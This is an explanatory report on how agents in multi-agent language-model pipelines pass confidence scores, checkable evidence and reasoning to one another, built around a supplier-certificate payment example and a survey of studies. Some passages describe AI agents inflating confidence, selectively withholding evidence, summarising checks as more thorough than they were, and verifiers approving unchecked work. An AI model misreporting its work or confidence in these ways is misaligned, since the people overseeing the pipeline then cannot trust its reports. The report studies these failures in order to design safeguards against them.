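*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea with a version of the model in which an answer counts for more when its sender states more confidence. In the urn, each answer might add a fraction of a ball equal to its confidence score. If three agents give the right answer at 0.8 and two give wrong answers at 0.5, the share of right balls rises from 60% to about 63%. If the scores are swapped, it falls to about 57%. The researchers proved that the expected chance of being right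 increases over the rounds, provided that more confident answers are more often correct.

They trained models to meet this condition using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn higher rewards. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B stated a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. Part of the reward was a logarithmic score. The rest was for answering correctly after reading the other agents' answers and confidence scores, so that the model would also learn how much weight to give them.

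The fairest test of the scores is a comparison with models trained to revise their answers without the confidence reward. When both kinds of debate began with deliberately varied answers, the confidence version scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons across six benchmarks, with an average gain of about 2.0 percentage points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The confidence version also beat a majority vote on every benchmark, by 0.2 to 6.2 points, though some of that advantage came from the varied starting answers.

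Lin and Hooi compared calibrated scores with raw ones, without retraining the models. GPT-4o mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4 on four benchmarks, using either self-reported scores or token probabilities. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past results and uses it to convert raw scores into probabilities, was the most reliable correction. It gave higher accuracy than raw scores in 12 of 16 comparisons and lower accuracy in three. The largest gain was 5.3 points, but gains were often below one point.

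Calibration helps most when two models use the confidence scale differently. In cases from the general knowledge benchmark MMLU where GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 disagreed and only one was right, the correct agent had the higher score after one round of debate 27% of the time with raw token probabilities and 57% of the time with scores calibrated by Platt scaling.

The study's larger gains, between debates with scores and debates without them, may be partly due to how the systems settled disagreements. When two agents still disagreed at the end, the system without scores picked an answer at random, whereas the system with scores took the more confident one. But individual agents also became more accurate. Llama's final accuracy on one set of reasoning tasks rose from 69.3% to 75.1%. The researchers fitted each calibration curve to questions from the same benchmark they tested on, however, and a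 company's supplier files may not resemble the cases used for calibration.

In a pipeline, unlike in a debate, agents do different jobs and usually can't reply to each other. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) studies a setup closer to a pipeline. Its method trains agents to send calibrated confidence scores and guides how later agents use them. This improved both accuracy and calibration compared with the same kind of system without scores.

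### Evidence against trusting stated scores

Without such training, models tend to overstate their confidence, and discussion can make this worse. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models argued opposite sides of policy questions in 60 debates and privately stated their chance of winning after each speech. Only one side can win, so the two sides' figures should add up to 100%, for an average of 50%. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or more.

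Average confidence also rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%, when models debated copies of themselves. When the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was 50%, they began at 50% on average but still ended at 57.1%. Winning a policy debate depends on persuasion, so these figures don't directly measure how models judge facts. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) later found a similar pattern among agents deliberating over questions with right and wrong answers. Their stated confidence rose by 5.5 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and by 10.5 points, to nearly 90%, in those that ended with a wrong one.

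Receivers can also give confident language too much weight. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gave a judge two answers to each question, one a neutral explanation of the truth and the other a forceful defence of a common falsehood. All five models they tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the falsehood, often with high confidence. Phi-4, one of the largest, stayed fairly confident even when it chose wrongly. The false answers combined certainty with emotional language, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

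*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) examines how a peer's apparent confidence affects the model receiving its answer. Peers did not state a score, so the researchers defined "perceived confidence" as the probability that the receiver itself gave to the peer's answer. GPT-4o mini changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer chose the option it had ranked second, but only 29% of the time when the peer chose the option it had ranked last. Receivers also changed their answers most when they were unsure of them. A plausible mistake, such as "the supplier renewed its certificate", is thus more likely to spread than an absurd one.

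Descriptions of the peer had smaller effects. The model changed its answer 51% of the time when the peer was described as having a graduate degree, compared with 46% for a high school diploma. The way peers' answers were presented mattered more. On factual questions, the model changed its answer in 30% of cases when peers gave reasons and in 21% to 22% when it received only counts, percentages or bare answers. When peers gave reasons, the number of peers on each side barely affected whether the model switched. Showing the disagreeing peers first also made it switch more often. Telling the model to be "agreeable" or "stubborn" made almost no difference on factual questions.

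More switching can help. In groups of five, the combination of features that encouraged switching led to unanimous correct answers on 29% of a set of difficult questions, compared with 16% for the combination that discouraged it. But these results suggest that a receiver's response to a score of 0.8 will depend on the wording, order and apparent status of the message as well as on the probability. A designer who wants a score to have a fixed effect should therefore have ordinary software apply the threshold.

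### What a single number leaves out

Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't explain why an agent is unsure. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that handoffs routinely erase doubt. In their example, an agent chooses among three search queries. It gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% in one case, and 36%, 34% and 30% in another. It sends the same query both times, so the receiver can't distinguish a firm decision from a near tie. The researchers call it confidence laundering when an uncertain decision becomes a tidy output, such as a completed form or a fluent answer, and later agents trust it more than they should.

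A score would distinguish the two queries, but the receiver couldn't tell from it how to resolve the doubt. The research agent might report 0.8 because the scan of the certificate is blurred, because two documents give different dates, or because nothing confirms that the certifying body granted the renewal. The receiver would need to get a better scan in the first case, compare the documents in the second, and ask the certifying body in the third. Shi and colleagues therefore propose passing on part of the sender's internal state, the numerical values that the model computes while producing its answer. The receiver could take these values directly as extra input.

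To test whether these states preserve uncertainty, the researchers had the small model Qwen-1.5B answer each question 20 times using a web search tool. They grouped the answers by meaning and labelled a question uncertain if its answers were spread widely across the groups. They then tested whether a predictor could identify the uncertain questions from the information a receiving agent might get. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen uncertain question above a randomly chosen certain one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

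| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and internal states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Internal states gave the best predictions, but the verbal description achieved more than half of their improvement over a score. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because about 79% of the questions counted as highly uncertain under the study's strict threshold. If the test questions had the same mix, a predictor that always answered "uncertain" would have done about as well as the one that read the description.

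The experiment also doesn't establish whether passing internal states is useful in practice. It tested whether a predictor could recover the spread of the model's answers, not whether a receiver made better decisions. If a model misreads a letter the same way every time, its answers don't vary, so their spread can't reveal the error. Passing internal states also requires access to the models' workings and a way to make one model's states usable by another, and people can't read those states as they would a sentence.

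A simpler reply would state the unresolved question: "Valid, 0.8. I found no confirmation that the certifying body granted the renewal." Or it could state the rejected alternative: "I treated the letter of 16 March as a renewal. It could be only an application." Either gives the analyst something specific to check. The descriptions in the experiment are the closest available test of such replies, and Shi and colleagues accept that words and scores remain useful when a risk is simple or easy to put into words. The risk with the certificate is of this kind. For a payment pipeline, a required field for the main open question seems a better first step than internal states, though no one has compared how the two affect decisions. The field would not help if the research agent never noticed the other reading, and an agent required to fill it in every time may start using stock phrases.

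### Scores from a sender with other interests

So far the sender has been honest and at worst mistaken. But the supplier might run its own agent, which reports with 95% confidence that the certificate is valid. The supplier gains from the payment, and its agent can report 95% as easily as 60%. Economists call such a message cheap talk because the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it.

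Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, the sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't and wants the receiver to act as though the fact were somewhat different. The receiver knows about this bias and allows for it. The receiver can't rely on exact reports, because a sender that expected to be believed would always exaggerate. At most, the receiver can learn which of a few broad ranges the truth lies in.

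In the standard example, applied to the certificate, the true chance that it is valid is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to estimate that chance accurately, with a penalty equal to the square of its error, while the sender wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. The most informative stable arrangement has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", however many decimal places the score field allows. If the sender wants the estimate to be too high by 0.25 or more, no message carries any information.

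Under the model, a receiver has no reason to distrust a sender that shares its goal. Agents that belong to one company may come close to sharing a goal, unless their training or instructions reward them for getting answers accepted or tasks finished. A compromised agent doesn't share the goal. Prasad and Nguyen offer indirect evidence on whether language models bluff. When they showed each side's stated confidence to its opponent, the average opening confidence was 63.5%, almost the same as the 64.1% that models gave privately. Overconfidence in these debates therefore doesn't look like bluffing, although the models had little to gain from misleading their opponents.

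Senders have an incentive to report their confidence honestly when false scores have consequences for them. The receiver's owner could record each sender's scores, compare them with the outcomes, and give less work or less weight to senders with high Brier penalties. This works only if someone eventually learns the outcomes, and it gives little protection against a sender that expects to deal with the owner only once.

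### What 0.8 would have told the payment agent

Suppose the research agent had been less sure of its reading, and the payment agent received "certificate valid, 0.8" on 4 May 2026. If the sender had a good record on similar files, the score would mean that about one in five such suppliers had no valid certificate. The payment agent could then decide by comparing costs, since paying is cheaper on average only if a wrong payment costs less than four times as much as a wrongly delayed one. Under the company's stricter rule, a one-in-five chance that the supplier has no valid certificate is a good reason to hold the money.

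The number would not have conveyed that the certificate expired on 31 March, that the only sign of a renewal was an application, or that one enquiry to the certifying body could settle the matter. If the analyst had also reported 0.8, the payment agent might have combined the two scores into 0.94, because it had no way to detect that both were based on the same letter. If the research agent had been as sure of its misreading as in the original example, it would have reported 0.95, and a payment agent with a threshold of 0.9 would have released the money.

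## Passing evidence that the receiver can check

The certificate's expiry date would have been more useful to the payment agent than any confidence score. An agent that receives the date and the page it came from can compare the date with the day of payment, however confident the sender was.

Material counts as evidence if the receiver can use it to test a claim without trusting the sender, so the same material can be evidence for one agent but not for another. A file name is evidence for an agent that can open the file. The analyst agent in the example has no access to the supplier's documents, so a file name gives it only another claim it cannot check, that the research agent read something.

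### What makes material checkable

A model generates a quotation the same way it generates the rest of its message, so it can misquote the document. A quotation is therefore only a claim about what the document says until the receiver, or ordinary software, can search the document for the quoted words. Tool output, such as a database record, is stronger evidence if the software that ran the tool copies it directly into the message, because the sender cannot alter it. If the sender retypes the output, it is no stronger than a quotation.

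Someone may change a linked document after the sender has read it. The sender can include a content hash with the link so that the receiver can detect this. The hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single character produces a different code. If the receiver opens the link, recalculates the hash and gets the same code, it has the version the sender read. A match doesn't show that the document is genuine, because the sender may have read a forgery.

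Citations can appear to support a claim without adding any real evidence for it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave models sets of five web pages about invented subjects. In 100 cases, the pages repeated a claim that traced back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post by someone who admitted to guessing. In 96 matching cases, at least two independent primary records supported the claim. Seven of the twelve models presented the weakly sourced claim as established fact in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five did so in at most 5%, while still accepting 79% to 100% of the well-sourced claims. However, some of these five were reacting to the wording of the original post. When all the pages had the same neutral style and differed only in which page cited which, only three models (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus) sharply distinguished one shared origin from two independent ones.

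The same study shows that a handoff can lose what the sender knows. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly assessed the sourcing in 97 of the 100 weak cases. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label for the sourcing cut this to 3. The label is a conclusion about the evidence, so the receiver still has to trust the sender's judgement. A weak receiver may nevertheless do better with the label than with the evidence itself. GPT-4o mini presented the claim as established in 22 of 30 cases when given the full list of which page cited which, and in none when given the verdict on the sourcing.

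Evidence also becomes less useful when the sender puts it into its own words. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found that forwarding a sender's restatement of a sentence of evidence, instead of the original sentence, lowered accuracy by 35 to 51 percentage points. A paraphrase that a model made directly from the original lowered it by at most 2 points, so rewording alone doesn't explain the drop. The senders' restatements also included their inferences. For example, a sender might restate "Application for renewal of safety certificate" as "The supplier renewed its certificate on 16 March." Between 59% and 73% of the restatements came from a sender that was backing a wrong answer at the time.

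### Copies and pointers

A sender can pass on the material itself or a pointer to it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a system in which several subagents search separately and condense their findings for a lead agent. A citation agent then goes through the documents and the finished report to find the passages to cite. Readers can then check the report, but the lead agent has already drawn its conclusions from the condensed findings.

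For some outputs, such as code, reports and charts, the company recommends that the subagent save its work in an external store and send the lead agent a short pointer to it. Passing everything through the lead agent's conversation can lose information, which Anthropic compares to a game of telephone. Pointers avoid that loss and the need to copy long outputs. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) repeats the warning that critical details often disappear after several handoffs through a coordinating agent. As one alternative, it describes a shared store that every agent reads and writes directly, though agents may then duplicate work or respond endlessly to one another's entries. Both documents draw on engineering experience, and neither measures how much information pointers preserve.

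Copies can add many tokens to the receiver's context. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, a developer describes accepting a coordinating agent's offer to check on its background agents. The agent's tool fetched one background agent's entire transcript, which added tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output to the main conversation. Copying a document also exposes another model to any instructions hidden in it.

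Pointers keep messages short, but the receiver needs access to the file and has to open it. A pointer to a 60-page file also leaves most of the search to the receiver. A more specific pointer is more useful. In an example from a UT Austin course slide, a subagent looking for the cause of a software fault must return the cause with the file and line number that show it.

A short quotation with a page number, a link and a hash combines most of the advantages. The receiver sees the decisive line immediately, software can confirm it, and the receiver opens the whole file only if something looks wrong. To use this format in the payment pipeline, the company would have to let the analyst read the supplier's files, or have software attach the cited page.

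### How a checkable figure turns into prose

Evidence is most useful before other agents have built on a claim. Singh and Pawar measured how quickly it becomes less useful in their pipeline of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer. The agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, answered 140 questions about companies' financial filings. As soon as the researcher finished, software altered two or three figures in its output, planting 346 errors in all. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

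In the paper's illustration, Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, and the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruption. The reviewer, who has no source documents, approves the text as well reasoned.

The researchers looked for the planted errors at each stage in two ways. GPT-4o acted as an auditor with no access to the true figures, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference figures.

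| Text examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection falls most steeply at the analyst's stage, where a figure that anyone could look up becomes a ratio, and a checker would have to work backwards to recover it. Part of the decline may be harmless, however, because the rates cover all 346 errors, including any that later agents left out and that a detector therefore couldn't find. In a separate run without checks, only 60.7% of the altered figures were still in the final report.

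A stronger auditor catches more errors, but not all of them. Without sources, Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the errors in the researcher's text and Qwen3.5 397B found 87.0%. Altered dollar amounts were harder to spot than altered percentages, because an inflated cost still looks plausible for a company of Boeing's size. "The certificate is valid" is equally plausible, and an auditor can't tell that it is wrong without seeing the date.

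### Gates at every handoff

A gate is a check at a handoff that can stop, correct or flag a message before the next agent reads it. Singh and Pawar tested gates in a second pipeline, where they planted the same errors and ran every agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gates were programs that compared numbers with reference figures and attached corrections for the next agent.

| | No check | One check at the end | Gates at all three handoffs |
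|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The researchers conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the tool. Their comparison can't establish this, because the end check ran after the last agent and could only record errors. The reports it checked were therefore bound to be about as wrong as the unchecked ones. The 42-point gap combines the benefit of checking early with the benefit of being able to make corrections. A fairer test would let the end check send the report back for revision.

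The gates also had the correct figures to compare against, which a deployed pipeline would have to get from its source documents. Singh and Pawar didn't test messages that carry citations, so their result is indirect support for passing evidence. It shows how much a simple check at a handoff can achieve when the source figures are available.

The quality score measures internal consistency rather than accuracy, because the model that assigned it had no access to the true figures. The score also seems noisy, since reports that went through the end check scored 0.28 higher than unchecked ones even though the check changed nothing in them. Some of the quality loss under gating is probably real, because in 87 of 266 interventions the next agent dropped the wrong figure without inserting the right one. Only one intervention rejected a correct figure.

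Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for the share of errors that survive a series of gates. It multiplies the shares that the individual gates miss. Their gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, which gives

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%,

compared with a measured survival of 16.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to rounding and to changes in how agents wrote the numbers. But the formula also assumes that an error which slips past the first gate is as likely as any other to be caught by the second, and their own data contradict this. All three gates together caught 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 points more than the first gate alone. That means 23.1% passed every gate, more than twice the formula's prediction. (Survival was lower than 23.1%, presumably because later agents left out some of the errors that no gate had caught.) Of the errors that passed the first gate,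 the formula implies that the other two would catch 57%. They caught about 6%.

One would expect this if the gates share a weakness. A number in a format that the matching program can't recognise will pass all three gates. A second gate is therefore more useful if it works differently from the first, for instance by comparing the expiry date with the payment date instead of looking the date up again.

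Errors don't always persist down a chain. In an experiment reported in *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), every agent saw the original prompt and all earlier outputs. Over chains of three agents, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. These agents were refining answers to general questions, where rewriting can remove a false claim, whereas the agents in the financial pipeline had to calculate with whatever figures they received.

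### Evidence failures in practice

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examines debates in which nobody had planted an error. The researchers classified 3,211 debates that ran for more than one round and ended in a wrong answer, on tasks including finance, medicine and programming. Something went wrong with evidence or tools in 1,430 of them (45%). In 715 debates, agents failed to find the evidence they needed or matched it to the wrong person, relation or question. In 567, they relied on weak or made-up support. In 300, they ignored a relevant result or didn't share it. A debate could fall into more than one of these groups.

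Agents misread a tool result or a passage in only 14 debates. The research agent's mistake is of this kind, and such mistakes may be common enough to design for despite the low count. Language models did most of the classification from records of the debates, and they may have missed misreadings that no agent questioned. Many of the debates also gave agents no documents to misread.

Mistakes with evidence were about as common in successful debates (39% of a sample of 500) as in comparable failed ones (38%). But agents failed to recover from their mistakes in only 37% of the successful debates, compared with 94% of the failed ones. Access to evidence still made a large difference. Letting agents retrieve passages cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining facts. One possible explanation is that agents often mishandle evidence but can use the source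 to correct their mistakes. Agreeing too early can prevent this. Agents that had done so were 2.8 times as likely to later ignore a tool's result as agents in comparable debates.

Evidence can also drop out of a conversation without anyone rejecting it. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke 710 ethical dilemmas and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements. They marked a statement as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue. They then divided the statements among agents and had them discuss for three rounds. By the end, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's response, depending on the model, the subject and which agents could talk to each other. Much of this loss came from the discussion itself. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 dropped 67.8% of the critical facts when agents all read one another's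 responses, compared with 19.2% when they went through three rounds without interacting.

Specific details were the most likely to be lost. On a scale from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (highly compressed information), the facts that were kept averaged 2.73 and those that were lost averaged 2.33. A discussion tends to compress a detail like an expiry date into "certification is in order".

It is less clear how much harm the lost facts did. The researchers found that groups misjudged 19.2% of the moral dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts in view. But the groups' agents had also received opposing positions to argue from, and a model that was right once may be wrong on a second attempt, so the lost facts may not explain every error. Wan and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a shared ledger of evidence that would preserve the original statements even when agents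 leave them out of the discussion.

### When the sender chooses what to show

A sender can mislead a receiver using only accurate quotations. The supplier chooses which files to send, so it could send the application and withhold a letter rejecting it. Economists have argued that this kind of selection should defeat itself. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces the argument to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. Suppose the time left on suppliers' certificates is spread evenly between 0 and 12 months, and a buyer pays more the longer it expects the cover to last. A supplier can show its certificate or stay silent, but it can't forge one.

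1. If every supplier stayed silent, the buyer would assume the average, 6 months.
2. Any supplier with more than 6 months left would then do better by showing its certificate.
3. The buyer would infer that silent suppliers have between 0 and 6 months left, and assume 3.
4. Suppliers with more than 3 months left would now show theirs, the estimate for the rest would fall to 1.5 months, and so on.

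In the end, a buyer who hears nothing concludes that the cover has run out. Economists call this process unravelling. A sceptical receiver gets all the evidence because withholding any of it looks like an admission.

The argument needs the receiver to know what the sender has. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails if the receiver is unsure how much evidence exists and the sender can't prove that it has none. Suppose half of all suppliers have no certificate to hand for innocent reasons, such as a lost file, and that their cover is spread in the same way. A silent supplier may be one of these, so the buyer can't assume the worst. The estimate stops falling at the cut-off c, where a supplier with c months left gains nothing by showing its certificate. At that point c equals the average cover of everyone who is silent:

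c = (½ × 6 + ½ × c/12 × c/2) / (½ + ½ × c/12)

The solution is c = 12(√2 − 1), or about 5 months. Every supplier with less cover remaining than that withholds its certificate.

The argument is also weaker if the buyer in the example can only pay or hold. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyses receivers that choose from a limited list of actions, which can let senders withhold information. If the buyer pays any supplier whose expected cover is at least 3 months, an estimate of 6 months is enough, so no supplier has a reason to show evidence. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists other conditions that can stop unravelling, including disclosure costs and evidence that only partly proves a claim.

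The company can remove most of this uncertainty by listing the documents it requires. If payment depends on a current certificate with a legible expiry date, the company doesn't pay when the certificate is missing, whatever the reason. The list won't reveal a letter that nobody knew to ask for, so it should also include the certifying body's latest decision on any pending application.

Even an honest research agent can quote only the passages that fit its conclusion. Software can help by attaching a list of every file the agent received. The analyst would then see the letter of 16 March listed, even if the agent didn't mention it.

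### Bad citations and unused evidence

Software can catch an invented quotation by searching the cited page for the words, but deciding whether a real quotation supports the claim takes judgement. The words "renewal of safety certificate" appear in the supplier's letter, so a message that quoted only those words would pass the search. If the message had to quote the whole line, it would include "Application for", but an agent or a person would still have to notice that the line refers only to an application.

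Checking everything would cancel much of the benefit of dividing the work, and Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems already use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. But few claims in a pipeline determine what happens next, and checks on dates, amounts and exact quotations don't need a language model. Singh and Pawar's three gates together added about 0.9 seconds. In the payment pipeline, only the supplier's cover on the day of payment needs checking.

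A receiver may also have the right evidence and fail to act on it. Gong and colleagues saw models cite the correct passage and then adopt the sender's wrong answer. Vague instructions to review the work are unlikely to prevent this. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether an output is good will approve whatever it receives, and recommends giving it explicit criteria, such as "Does page 1 show an expiry date on or after 4 May 2026?" Since the answer depends only on two dates, software can compare them instead of the analyst, who then has no opportunity to defer to the research agent.

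### The expiry date and the page reference

Besides its verdict, the research agent's message needs an expiry date, a file, a page and the exact line containing the date. A gate between the research agent and the analyst then checks that the line appears on the page, that it contains the stated date, and that the date is no earlier than the day of payment.

The research agent still believes that the supplier has renewed. If it copies the date from the certificate, the gate finds the line on page 1 but holds the money because the cover ended 34 days before the payment. The agent might instead assume that the renewal added a year and enter 31 March 2027. If it cites the certificate for this, the gate rejects the message because the page shows 2026. If it cites the letter of 16 March, the gate finds no expiry date there. The missing date might lead the research agent to notice that it has only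 an application.

Without the page reference, the gate would have accepted "31 March 2027", because it would have had no source to check the date against. The gate also depends on the certificate being genuine and still in force. If the supplier had altered the date on the scan, or the certifying body had withdrawn the certificate in April, every check would still have passed. To detect either problem, the company would have to ask the certifying body directly, since all its other evidence came from the supplier.

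## Passing the sender's reasoning

The gate in the payment pipeline can stop a false date without anyone knowing why the research agent got it wrong. Finding the misreading is harder, because someone has to see how the agent inferred a renewal from an application. If the research agent sends its reasoning with its verdict, the analyst has a chance to see this.

Several kinds of text go by the name of reasoning. They differ in who writes them and when:

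| Text | Who produces it | What it might contain in the certificate example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | The model, while it works | "Expires 31 March, payment is 4 May. Was it renewed? Second file, 16 March, renewal of safety certificate. Good, no gap." |
| Summary of the trace | Usually another model, run by the provider | "Checked the expiry date and confirmed the renewal." |
| Rationale | The sender, after reaching its conclusion | "The certificate is valid because the supplier renewed it before it expired." |
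| Action log | The software around the model | Opened certificate, page 1. Opened letter of 16 March, page 1. Sent verdict. |

The raw trace shows the mistake most directly, since a reader can see that the agent took the letter's subject line for a renewal. The summary describes the same step as "confirmed", which makes the check sound better than it was. The model can't embellish the action log, which shows that the research agent never contacted the certifying body, but the log doesn't record how the agent understood the letter.

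Developers can't always get the raw trace. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can read everything it generates. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes two such models that provide their full chain of thought, or reasoning trace. But by mid-2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all returned only summaries for their newest closed models, while DeepSeek's interface returned the trace itself. Google Cloud's developer documentation, which now covers Gemini 4, also describes "thought signatures", which are encrypted records of a model's reasoning. The developer sends them back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning, and some requests fail without them. Neither the developer nor an agent built on another company's model can read them.

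In a pipeline of closed models, sharing the sender's reasoning usually means sharing a summary or a rationale. The two main experiments on the subject both used explanations that agents wrote in their messages, so they are closer to this case than to sharing raw traces.

### The argument for sharing everything

The best-known case for passing on more is *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a June 2025 article by Walden Yan, chief product officer of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes the article's two principles: "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", and "actions carry implicit decisions", with the warning that conflicting decisions cause trouble.

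The certificate example fits the second principle well. The research agent also decided that the letter counted as a renewal when it reported "valid", and the analyst builds on that decision without knowing anyone made it.

Yan uses "trace" more broadly than most researchers do. According to *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan that September, the shared context should include the code files an agent examined, the questions it asked and the answers it received, which are evidence as well as reasoning. An analyst that received the research agent's whole history would also have the letter, and might catch the mistake just by reading it.

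Yan also gave an example of what goes wrong when agents share less. In some earlier coding systems, a large model described an edit and a small model carried it out. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description and made the wrong edit, according to a passage from Yan's article quoted in *evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*. By 2025, a single model more often did both jobs. The passage describes engineering experience and gives no failure rates.

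Cognition has since softened its position. In a second article, which Cognition (2026) announced on 22 April, Yan wrote that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works. In these systems, several agents contribute ideas and analysis, but only one at a time makes changes. The company's guidelines still include the older principle of sharing as much context as possible, according to ZenML's *multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*.

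One of the designs in the 2026 article does the opposite, however. Devin's reviewing agent starts with a clean context, so it reads the code without the history of the agent that wrote it. A summary on the blog gu-log reports that it finds two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Without figures for a reviewer that did see the history, this doesn't establish that a clean context is better. It does suggest that an agent that checks work, such as the analyst in the payment pipeline, may do better if it hasn't read the writing agent's argument for it. An agent that continues the work still needs to know what was decided and why.

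### Removing reasoning from the conversation

Chun and Ahmed tested how much the reasoning in messages contributes to accuracy. They sorted the text in their 41,330 conversations into answers, reasoning and three other kinds. Then they reran the same problems, each time masking one kind of text in every message before the next agent read it. Masking random text of similar length changed accuracy by no more than 1.2 percentage points, so larger changes should come from the content of the masked text.

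The agents were copies of one of two open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B or Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, and worked in five designs. The effects were largest in mathematics. The table lists the Coder model's figure first and Instruct's second.

| Design | Accuracy with full messages | Change without answers | Change without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents in sequence | 32.6%, 34.8% | +17.1, +17.7 | +15.5, +18.1 |
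| Planner, solver, reviewer | 59.2%, 59.9% | +10.9, +10.6 | −15.9, −18.6 |
| Debate with a judge | 60.1%, 58.1% | +1.2, −0.1 | −4.0, −1.8 |
| Joint revision until most agree | 76.6%, 63.0% | +2.2, +7.7 | +8.5, −1.3 |
| Joint revision, then a vote | 77.5%, 62.9% | +1.2, +6.2 | +5.7, −1.7 |

Removing answers did little harm, with a maximum loss of 1.7 points across the three subjects (mathematics, question answering and code). Removing reasoning had large effects in both directions, but these nearly cancelled out when averaged over the five designs. The average change for each model and subject was between −1.7 and +2.0 points.

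According to the paper's abstract, the absence of reasoning and verification "significantly degrades performance", but the detailed results are much weaker. Removing reasoning lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount in three of the 30 combinations of design, subject and model, and raised it significantly in four. Removing verification, meaning explicit checks of the reasoning, lowered accuracy significantly in one combination and raised it significantly in five.

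All three losses from removing reasoning occurred in the design with a planner, and the prompts may explain this. They told the planner to write only a plan, without calculations or answers, and told the solver to follow that plan strictly. Nearly everything in a planner's message therefore counted as reasoning, and when the researchers masked it, the solver was left to follow a plan that was mostly missing. The 18.6-point loss was probably due more to removing instructions than to removing an explanation.

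The gains from removing answers also need careful interpretation, because masking did not always hide the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the message opens with "Answer: $90" and then explains the sum. The mask covered the opening label, but the explanation still ended with the calculation and its result, $90. The masked answers averaged only about 25 characters, so a receiver could often still read the sender's answer a few lines later. Removing the answer stated separately from its reasoning seems to have produced the gains. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that changing little more than the final answer line can flip a receiver's decision.

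Results for the rarer kinds of text look unreliable. Without statements that an answer was unchanged, one chain's accuracy on code apparently rose from 35% to 100%, although fewer than 1% of its messages had contained such a statement. Such a jump would make sense only if the figure covered a handful of conversations.

The researchers then reran failed problems with a prompt that required each agent to explain its answer, check it, and refer to the previous agent's message. This recovered up to 86% of the problems that had failed only because of the masking, so it mostly restored what the masking had taken away. Among problems that had failed both with and without masking, average recovery ranged from 4% to 30%, depending on the model and the subject. The paper reports no comparison with rerunning the failed problems without the new prompt. The researchers also did not use the prompt on problems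 the agents had already solved, so it might turn some right answers into wrong ones.

Passing on the reasoning more than doubled the Coder agents' token use on mathematics problems, from an average of 1,800 tokens per problem without it to 3,900 with full messages.

### Wrong answers with useful reasoning

Averages over whole conversations can't show the effect of a single message. *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of each message separately. It focuses on messages that end in a wrong answer but still help the receiver, such as one with a correct equation and an arithmetic slip.

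Five agents each wrote a message about the same problem without seeing the others' work. Another agent, the integrator, read all five and gave the final answer. The value of a message is

P(integrator is right with all five messages) − P(integrator is right without this one).

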